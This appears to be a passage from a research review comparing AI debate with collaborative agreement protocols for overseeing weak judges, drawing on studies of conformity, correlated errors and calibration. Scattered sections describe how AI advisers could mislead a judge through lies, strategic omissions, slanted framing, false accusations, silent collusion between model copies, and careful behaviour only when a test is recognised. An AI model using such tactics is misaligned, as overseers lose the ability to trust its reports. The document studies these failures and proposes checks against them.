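Let $T$ be the probability of a truth consensus, $W$ the probability of an agreement trap and $D$ the probability of continued disagreement, so that $T + W + D = 1$. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the advisers offer it one right and one wrong. Suppose the judge always adopts an answer on which the advisers agree. Its accuracy after Disagreement Resolution is then about $T + qD$. A debate always ends in disagreement, so the judge's accuracy after one is $q$. Collaboration wins when

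$$T + qD > q.$$

Subtracting $qD$ from both sides gives $T > q(1-D)$. Since $1 - D = T + W$, this is the same as

$$\frac{T}{T+W} > q.$$

The left side is the share of agreements that are right, so letting the advisers agree helps if their agreements are right more often than the judge would be when choosing between the advisers.

Suppose that out of 100 disputes, 60 end in a truth consensus, 30 in an agreement trap and 10 in continued disagreement. A judge who picks the right side 55% of the time would get 65.5 right on average after Disagreement Resolution ($60 + 0.55 \times 10$) and 55 after debate. A judge who picks the right side 75% of the time would get 67.5 right after Disagreement Resolution and 75 after debate. The two methods do equally well for a judge who is right two thirds of the time, because two thirds of the agreements (60 of 90) are also right.

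The calculation uses the same $q$ for both methods, although disputes that remain unresolved after five turns may be harder than most. It also implies that a better judge helps debate much more than it helps Disagreement Resolution. If the advisers nearly always agree, $D$ is close to zero and the judge's ability hardly matters.

### The results on 620 questions

Jiang and colleagues took their questions from three expert-level exams. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder than either. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers kept only the 620 questions on which the two advisers disagreed and one was right. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, were the judges. With two judges, two pairs and three exams, there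 were 12 conditions.

The table shows average accuracy. In double consultancy, each adviser wrote five rounds of argument.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Better adviser alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
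| Both pairs | 19.6% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions, and eight of those leads were statistically significant. Neither of debate's two leads was.

For the pair with GPT-4o, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement Resolution led by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. The derivation predicts this reversal, which also fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps judges who can check a critic's claims themselves. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from three judges and one pair of advisers.

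### Simpler ways to use two advisers

Double consultancy beat debate by almost eight points on average. In eight of the 12 conditions, the judge did worse after the advisers had answered each other than after they had argued separately. Much of Disagreement Resolution's 13-point lead over debate therefore reflects how badly debate went; its lead over double consultancy is only five points.

That lead also depends on the advisers. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, double consultancy did better than Disagreement Resolution, entirely because of the results on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Sonnet 4 started with the right answer to 64% of those questions, but after the two advisers talked, the judges got only about 38% right. Since this pair almost always reached agreement, about six in ten of these conversations must have ended in an agreement trap.

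An even simpler policy is to find out which adviser is usually better and always take its answer. This would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than Disagreement Resolution. The protocol may therefore mostly let the stronger adviser win.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues randomly dropped questions until each adviser in a pair was right about half the time, so that always following the same adviser would score about 50%. Disagreement Resolution averaged 59% across the 12 conditions and debate 42%, with Disagreement Resolution ahead in 11. The exchange therefore carries some information about who is right, beyond which adviser is stronger. But the gain over following one adviser is about nine points, and on Humanity's Last Exam the pair with GPT-4o scored only 34% to 36%.

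### Debates that did worse than a coin toss

Jiang and colleagues assume that a judge with no ability chooses at random between the two answers, and that any ability can only help, so in theory debate should not score below 50% in this experiment. Yet it scored below 50% in seven of the 12 conditions, and slightly below 50% overall. The lowest scores, 32.6% and 34.7%, are too low to be bad luck alone.

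One possible explanation is that the judge often chose an answer that neither debater had given. The theory assumes this is rare, but the researchers report its frequency only for Disagreement Resolution. The other possible explanation is that the debates drew the judge towards the wrong side, as they apparently did with Gemma 3 4B in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

In either case, the theory does not describe these judges well. If a weak judge is worse than a coin toss at choosing between arguments, the case for keeping arguments away from it is stronger than the theory implies. But this result does not show how Disagreement Resolution would compare with a debate that works, such as one in which a critic may concede. The comparison also changed several things at once. The collaborating advisers could switch answers, were told to weigh each conflict fairly, and gave the judge a final position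 instead of a long dispute.

### A judge with almost nothing to do

When the advisers agreed on an answer, the judge almost always adopted it, although the accuracy figures imply that more than 200 of those agreements were wrong. Its power to override them made almost no difference, and nearly all the accuracy came from the advisers. Deferring was still sensible, because the judge gets only 20% of such questions right alone.

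How well the advisers protect the judge depends on when they change their minds. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each adviser kept or changed a right or wrong answer in a turn. Their counts give the following rates:

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

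An ideal adviser would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second. GPT-4o gave way almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so the judge could learn very little from its agreement. Kimi K2 Thinking was much better at telling when to give way, which probably explains why its pair did so much better.

The advisers' stated confidence was not much help either. Jiang and colleagues prove that collaboration beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the advisers are *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. They convert low, medium and high confidence into probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Let $\beta$ be the average squared difference between an adviser's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and take the worse of the two advisers. The proof then guarantees that

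$$T \ge 1 - 8\beta.$$

Even an adviser that is always right and always says "high" has a $\beta$ of 0.0625 on this scale, so the strongest guarantee possible with these measurements is that at least half of the conversations end in a truth consensus.

The advisers scored between 0.07 and 0.14 in turns that ended with a right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 in turns that ended with a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the advisers were well calibrated when they moved towards the truth. But an adviser that said "high" every time would get similar scores, 0.06 for right answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, so the advisers seem to have been nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

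The switching rates also suggest that a dishonest adviser could do more harm in this protocol than in a debate, although Jiang and colleagues consider the two similarly vulnerable. An adviser that wanted a wrong answer to win could refuse to switch, and a partner that gives in as easily as GPT-4o would probably agree within a turn or two. In a debate, the honest adviser has to keep arguing against the wrong answer.

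The protocol also leaves out much of what a joint brief would contain. If the two dosing reviewers followed it, the official might receive two recommendations to reject the change, each with a few steps of reasoning. The protocol would not require them to agree on how the ward form works, or to mention the delayed doses once both favoured rejection. Their lists of conflicts would be more useful to the official than their shared verdict, because the lists record which points each reviewer conceded and why.

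### Why AI advisers give way

A language model may change its answer even when nobody disagrees with it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o a set of multiple-choice questions and studied the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider alone, 37% of the answers changed. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their advisers would switch when reconsidering alone, so some of the switches in their experiment may have had nothing to do with the other adviser's arguments.

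Hao and colleagues then looked at the copies that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone. When shown the other copies' answers without any reasons, 29% of these copies switched to one of them. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, only slightly more than the 295 that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The other 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

The number of peers on each side mattered a great deal. In a further experiment, the researchers used the answer key to control how many of four peers gave the right answer:

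| Peers with the right answer | Accuracy after seeing the peers' answers |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer rarely prevailed against three who shared a wrong answer. With only two advisers, neither can outvote the other, but a developer who adds more for safety could create a majority that outvotes the one who is right.

After reading their peers' full reasoning, the copies averaged 45.9% accuracy on the disputed questions, compared with 42.2% when they reconsidered alone. But across all 4,900 questions in the experiment, their majority vote was right 77.35% of the time under both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, exchanging reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong, so a judge who saw only the group's final answer would have gained nothing from the discussion. The exchange also used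 57% more text.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that discussion often made groups of AI models less accurate. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared each group's majority vote before and after discussion. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school mathematics. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. Models abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, and were most likely to do so when no other model in the group agreed with them.

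These findings seem to contradict those of Hao and colleagues, who saw more corrections than new errors. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Hao and colleagues studied only disputed questions, and just 37% of the first answers were right, so there were many mistakes to correct. Wynn and colleagues included questions that every model first answered correctly, so there were more right answers to lose. Their models were also small and are now old, although one of them, GPT-4o mini, was also a judge in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

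Wynn and colleagues told models that only correctness counted, promising each a payoff for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The models still gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Instructions also made little difference when Jiang and colleagues tested advisers on GPQA. The judge's accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% whether they told an adviser to seek agreement or to resist it.

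Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, did find that such instructions have an effect. They attribute much of the problem to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree too readily, and wrote eight sets of instructions ranging from stubborn independence to keeping the peace above all else. Groups did worst when every member was a peacemaker and best when they combined peacemakers with troublemakers, so making every adviser as stubborn as possible would not work best.

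They also counted how often discussion failed to bring every model to the right answer on questions where the models had disagreed and at least one had been right. For two models without a judge, the failure rate was 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 80% to 86% on common-sense questions. When a judge decided after a two-model debate, it chose wrongly in 36% to 46% of cases.

The comparison favours the judge somewhat, because a discussion that ended in disagreement counted as a failure. The judge was also not weak, since it was Qwen3-32B, one of the models that took part in the discussions. With a judge of that quality, letting it hear the dispute seems better than having two advisers settle it between themselves.

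Why models yield is less certain. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes much of the yielding to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings train models to be agreeable and, as a side effect, not to dissent. It also describes conformity as only one of three ways hearing from peers can damage a model's reasoning, and finds that the mix of the three differs between models.

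Models can also express agreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three newer models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in at least 92% of comparisons, a model ended with the same answer it started with.

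Positions may have moved so little because opinion questions have no right answer for the models to move toward. Still, anyone reading a conversation between advisers should be wary of its tone. If the dosing reviewers write warmly about each other's points, that may reflect their instructions more than their views, so the official should ask each of them separately for a verdict.

### Collaborating without having to agree

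Advisers can help each other find the truth without aiming for a shared answer. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for two models to decide whether an AI system's answer contained a mistake. In competitive debate, each model defended an assigned side. In consensus-seeking debate, the models revised their views towards agreement. In the researchers' own collaborative version, each model added evidence the other had missed, conceded good points and listed possible weaknesses in its own claims, while a program checked its quotations. A judge then decided, whether or not the models agreed.

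The researchers scored each method with $F_2$, which penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. If $P$ is the share of flagged answers that really contain a mistake, and $R$ is the share of mistaken answers that the method flags, then

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

The table shows average scores out of 100 over ten runs. The first adviser in each pair also acted as the judge where the method needed one.

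| Advisers | Better adviser alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

When one adviser was much weaker than the other, consensus-seeking debate lost the benefit of the stronger adviser, which dropped correct objections to reach agreement. The collaborative method kept more of those objections, but it beat consensus-seeking debate by at most 2.6 points. When it paired GPT-4o mini with Mistral Small, it did worse than GPT-4o mini alone.

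Competitive debate did far worse, and Chen and colleagues found that its debaters often invented evidence and overstated their confidence. But part of the gap may come from how the researchers ran and scored the debates. The debaters had to take opposite sides even when they agreed, so one had to defend a view it did not hold. When the researchers held debates only on answers the models disagreed about, the scores rose but stayed below those of the collaborative method. $F_2$ also favours methods that flag many answers as mistaken. If 60% of the answers contained mistakes, a method that flagged every answer would score 88.

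Chen and colleagues also prove that the collaborative method is at least as good as seeking consensus, which is at least as good as competing, but their proof compares the methods unevenly. A contest of this kind can have several equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither adviser could do better by changing only its own strategy. For competitive debate, the proof uses the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, in which the debaters' messages carry no information. For the other two methods, it uses the best one. It also assumes that collaborating advisers want to inform the judge. So the proof shows that competition does not guarantee useful arguments, but it does not show that collaboration does.

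The judge in these experiments was as capable as one of the advisers, so the results provide little evidence about how a much weaker judge would do. The collaborative method also skips the discussion whenever both advisers initially give the same verdict. This saves computation, but if both advisers have missed the same mistake, nobody checks for it again.

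## When agreement exposes manipulation and when it hides it

Two advisers may agree because both are right, because both have made the same mistake, or because neither wants the judge to know something. The joint brief looks the same in each case. Requiring both advisers to approve the brief protects the judge only if at least one of them notices what is misleading and would be worse off letting it through. Open argument also requires a judge who can tell a good objection from a bad one. The better method for protecting the dosing official therefore depends on the kind of manipulation.

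### A lie that the other adviser can catch

Suppose the reviewer in favour lies by saying that every dose passes through the ward form. If the reviewer against knows about the import path and wants the change rejected, it refuses to sign, so the sentence never reaches the official, who does not have to understand the dispute. In open argument, the reviewer against can call the sentence false, but the official must then decide which reviewer to believe.

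Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a game and leave lies out of their analysis. Their reason is that a lie does not pay if the opponent can point it out and the judge can then test it and penalise the liar. Let $k$ be the probability that the opponent knows a statement is false, and $t$ the probability that the judge can confirm this once the opponent objects. If the liar gains $G$ when the lie stands and loses $L$ when the judge exposes it, lying pays on average when

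$$(1-kt)\,G > kt\,L.$$

With $k = 0.8$ and $t = 0.5$, the lie stands 60% of the time, and lying is worthwhile unless the penalty is at least 1.5 times the gain. In a joint brief, the opponent's refusal alone removes the lie, so it reaches the official only 20% of the time. The joint brief's advantage grows as the judge gets weaker.

However, an adviser can also veto a true sentence by pretending to think it false. The risk is realistic, because when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and make false accusations. An argument would at least show the official both the true sentence and the false objection. A joint brief would omit both unless the reviewers also had to list what they refused and why, as in the two-stage procedure.

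### Facts that one side would rather leave out

An opponent who removes lies out of self-interest will also remove true facts that hurt their case. Suppose twelve facts matter to the dosing decision. Five help only the case for approval, five help only the case against it, and two help neither. If each reviewer strikes out whatever hurts their side, the official's brief will contain only the two facts that help neither. If the reviewers argue instead, the official hears the other ten but may never hear those two. Governments cut the 2014 climate summary in much the same way. The hidden-profile experiments show that even honest groups leave out facts that only one member knows.

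Argument needs enough time to work. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, the debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge who can take in only a limited number. If one debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, the judge reaches the right answer whatever the opponent does. If that debater is even one turn short, the judge can end up completely wrong. An official who allows each reviewer three points therefore has no guarantee of a right answer when four facts matter.

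Some questions are also harder for the honest side. Suppose all ten import paths keep the zero. A reviewer has to cover all ten to prove it, while an opponent who denies it only has to avoid mentioning them.

An opponent can also waste the other side's turns with what Kovařík and Carey call *distracting evidence*, which sounds serious and takes effort to explain away. The reviewer against might point out, truthfully, that the new routine cuts off long drug names. The reviewer in favour then has to use a turn to explain that the pumps identify drugs by a code. Some distractions take the honest debater several turns to answer, so the debate may end before the official hears about the delayed doses.

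Argument thus brings out more relevant facts than a joint brief from which either side can remove material, but also more irrelevant ones. A rule like the Tax Court's, under which neither side may refuse a true fact as irrelevant, would put most of the missing facts into the joint brief. The official would still have to read about the drug names, but the explanation could appear next to them.

### True sentences that mislead together

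A text can mislead without containing a lie or leaving anything out. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term *pragmatic distortion* for true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 AI model configurations on 160 scenarios, each with six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. For each scenario, the model wrote one neutral summary and another for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. Both kinds of summary contained about 99% of the facts. But the goal led all 12 configurations to describe the facts in more favourable language. Calling a cost of up to $8,900 "just $8,900" would count as more favourable. The goal also led 11 of them to put the favourable facts significantly earlier.

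An opposing adviser can object to the word "just". Slant created by order and emphasis is harder to veto, because no single sentence is at fault, and checking that every agreed fact appears in the brief would not reveal it. The models in *JANUS* wrote alone, however, so the experiment did not measure how much slant an opponent would have removed.

Readers can also draw an unsupported conclusion from accurate sentences. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave AI models selections of accurate material about news events. In one case, posts said a police officer was present when an attack began and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts did not establish. Most of the 14 models accepted most of the unsupported claims. Neither majority votes nor a further model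 that reviewed the reports alongside the original posts solved the problem.

Both dosing reviewers could agree that "The new routine passes every existing test" and "The tests include doses from the pharmacy's system". An official might infer that the pharmacy's doses are safe, even though no test includes a dose written without its leading zero. If both reviewers make the same inference, neither will object. In an argument, the reviewer arguing against the routine has a reason to ask whether the conclusion follows. The official may also read a joint brief less critically than two opposing memos, as mock jurors seem to have done with testimony from a neutral expert.

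Debate does not remove slant entirely either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which a debater gives a series of estimates and an opponent can challenge any of them. The judge upholds a challenge only if the estimate is wrong by more than a set tolerance, so the debater can shift every estimate slightly in the same direction without losing a challenge. Over many rounds, these shifts can convey a good deal about a question the judge never asked, even if the verdict is correct.

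A reviewer that rounds every small risk down could thus be right about the decimal point and still leave the official trusting the software company too much. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a consistent slant across several rounds, which limits the problem but gives the judge more to check.

### What a second endorsement is worth

If both reviewers trust the same outdated manual, neither has a reason to veto a false sentence based on it, and the official sees that sentence with both signatures. How much assurance the second signature adds depends on how independent the reviewers' judgements are.

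Suppose half of all claims are true, and each adviser endorses a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. An endorsement from one adviser then makes a claim 82% likely to be true ($0.9/(0.9+0.2)$). Now suppose the two advisers share a single judgement with probability $c$ and otherwise judge independently. The probability that a claim they both endorse is true is

$$\frac{0.9c + 0.9^2(1-c)}{0.9c + 0.9^2(1-c) + 0.2c + 0.2^2(1-c)}.$$

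| Judgements the advisers share | Both endorse a true claim | Both endorse a false claim | A jointly endorsed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 4% | 95% |
| Half | 85.5% | 12% | 88% |
| All | 90% | 20% | 82% |

If the advisers share every judgement, the second one adds nothing. If they share half, the second adds less than half of what an independent adviser would. Agreement is even weaker evidence when most claims are false. If only one claim in five is true, a claim that both advisers endorse is 84% likely to be true when they judge independently, but only 53% likely when they share every judgement.

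Joint drafting can make judgements less independent, since advisers who confer before giving their views may adopt each other's. Chen and colleagues saw models in consensus-seeking debates copy each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking the answer separately.

Open argument can expose a shared error if having to attack makes an adviser check something it otherwise would not. The reviewer arguing against might type ".5" into the ward form because it needs an objection, and discover that the manual is wrong. But having to object can also lead advisers to raise false objections, so this helps only if the official can have the test repeated.

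### How often AI models make the same mistake

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

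A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the Colombian questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right. A group that must agree can easily lose an answer that only a minority holds. In an argument, the official would at least hear that answer, though a weak judge might not recognise it as right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges, the panel is worth about

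$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two advisers would be worth 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

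Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, and because any surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

The evidence on software is more encouraging. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment on whether independently written programs fail independently. AI coding agents wrote programs from one specification, and the 48 that passed an initial screening ran on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous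 parts of the specification, much as the dosing reviewers' error comes from one manual.

Even so, taking the majority output of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. An official can still benefit from consulting several advisers who share some errors, if the official doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

An AI judge may also share the advisers' mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A weak judge model from the same developer as its advisers could therefore find the advisers' shared error especially convincing.

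### Advisers who gain by keeping quiet

In Kovařík and Carey's game, one debater's gain is the other's loss. They warn that without this assumption, debaters may cooperate at the expense of accuracy, on the principle "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". This might happen if both debaters earn a reward when both answers look good, or if both lose when the debate is inconclusive.

A joint brief creates a shared reward of this kind if the advisers gain by agreeing. Suppose a favourable verdict is worth one point, and each dosing reviewer has a 50% chance of getting one if neither mentions the import path. By exposing the path, the reviewer arguing the case against could raise its chance to 90%, an expected gain of 0.4 points. But if each reviewer gets a bonus for a signed brief, and exposing the path would end the agreement, that reviewer does better by staying silent if its bonus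 exceeds 0.4 points.

The developer can restore the opposition between the reviewers by giving the same bonus for a refusal whose reasons prove sound. The reviewer opposed to approval then gains 0.4 points by speaking, just as it would in an argument. If both reviewers want approval, however, neither gains by speaking, and the developer would have to reward disclosure separately.

Advisers can also fail to challenge each other without meaning to deceive anyone. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each debater's payoff is $wv - d$, where $v$ is the number of true beliefs it ends up with, $d$ is the number of times it changed its mind about a proposition, and $w$ is how much it values truth.

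In a model of two debaters, arguments that force one of them to change position bring the pair closer to the truth, but each would rather the other made the effort. When both avoid such arguments, they end up with fewer true beliefs. Valuing truth more can sometimes make the outcome worse. But if debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, less confrontational strategies do better in long debates. The model has no judge, but it suggests how two sincere reviewers could sign a weak brief because neither wanted to reopen the analysis.

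Debate between copies of one model is also at risk. Kenton and colleagues' critic did not become lenient when its opponent was the same model, but copies trained with opposed rewards may not have opposed aims afterwards. If a model has come to prefer that officials approve AI-written code, both copies have that preference. Each could predict from its own silence that the other would stay silent too, so they would not need secret signals. They might argue fiercely about whether nurses read the screen and never mention the imports.

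Copies can also agree on a mistake by accident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from each model set-up. In one comparison on graduate-level science questions, 77% of the results were highly consistent, and 48% of those were wrong. Confident errors also recurred across models from different companies.

### Checking whether an agreement is honest

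*Separate drafts* written before the writers have any contact, like the lists in the two-stage procedure, let the official see which facts were left out of the final brief and ask why. Separate drafts do not correct a mistake that the writers share, as Hu and colleagues found when they locked five analysts' reports before anyone assessed the target claim. Jiang and colleagues also began with separate answers, but they did not test the process without that step.

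Asking about *a claim and its opposite* can reveal some shared errors even if the official does not know the answer. The official could ask each reviewer whether every pharmacy order passes through the ward form, and separately whether some orders bypass it. Exactly one of these is true, so if both reviewers accept both, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues tested this method on pairs of models with three sets of claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It misses the most worrying errors, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers look just like correct ones.

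*Planted errors* can expose that kind too. The official could change a few facts in the files that both reviewers receive and, knowing which version is false, check whether the brief repeats the errors. Reviewers who jointly miss 10% of such errors would catch 30 in a row only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30}$), so 30 straight catches would be good evidence that they miss fewer than 10%.

But the official can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of, and a capable model might recognise tests and be careful only during them. Nobody appears to have tried this check on joint briefs. The official would also have to remove every planted error before anyone used the brief.

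A third reviewer could earn a reward for each relevant fact it finds missing from the brief. The reward should depend on omissions that the official can confirm, since a reviewer rewarded for every objection would probably object to everything. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest choosing the most accurate reviewer available over one from a different model family. They found that general truth detectors, which read a model's internal activations, ranked shared errors better than a detector trained specifically to find those errors.

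This arrangement also seems untested. In the nearest test, Hu and colleagues built a separate monitor to check whether the evidence directly supported a claim. The monitor's assessment improved the decisions of all four models they tried it with.

For the points still in dispute, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order. If the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. They derive this from their model and did not test it on AI debaters or human judges.

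The official's spot checks do not depend on any adviser's motives, so they can catch collusion as well as honest mistakes. If 10% of the statements in a long brief are false, five random checks find at least one of them 41% of the time. Checks work much better when they target statements that are more likely to be false. When Gorbett and colleagues' detector ranked claims that two models had both accepted, between 31% and 48% of the claims in its top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly chosen ones. If each check had a 40% chance of finding a false statement, five checks would find at least one 92% of the time. However, the detector needs access to the models' internal activations, and it performed much worse on unfamiliar sets of claims.

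Spot checks can also deter lies. If the official tests one statement in ten, a reviewer who lies loses on average when the penalty is more than nine times the gain, even if the other reviewer colludes. The fines in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment depended on known answers, which a spot check supplies for a few statements. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* suggests that a few may be enough, although its experiment involved one model and its evaluator, not two advisers writing a brief.

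The official cannot spot-check a sentence that both reviewers left out of the brief. Some checks should therefore test the software directly, for instance by sending doses in unusual formats through every route to a test pump.
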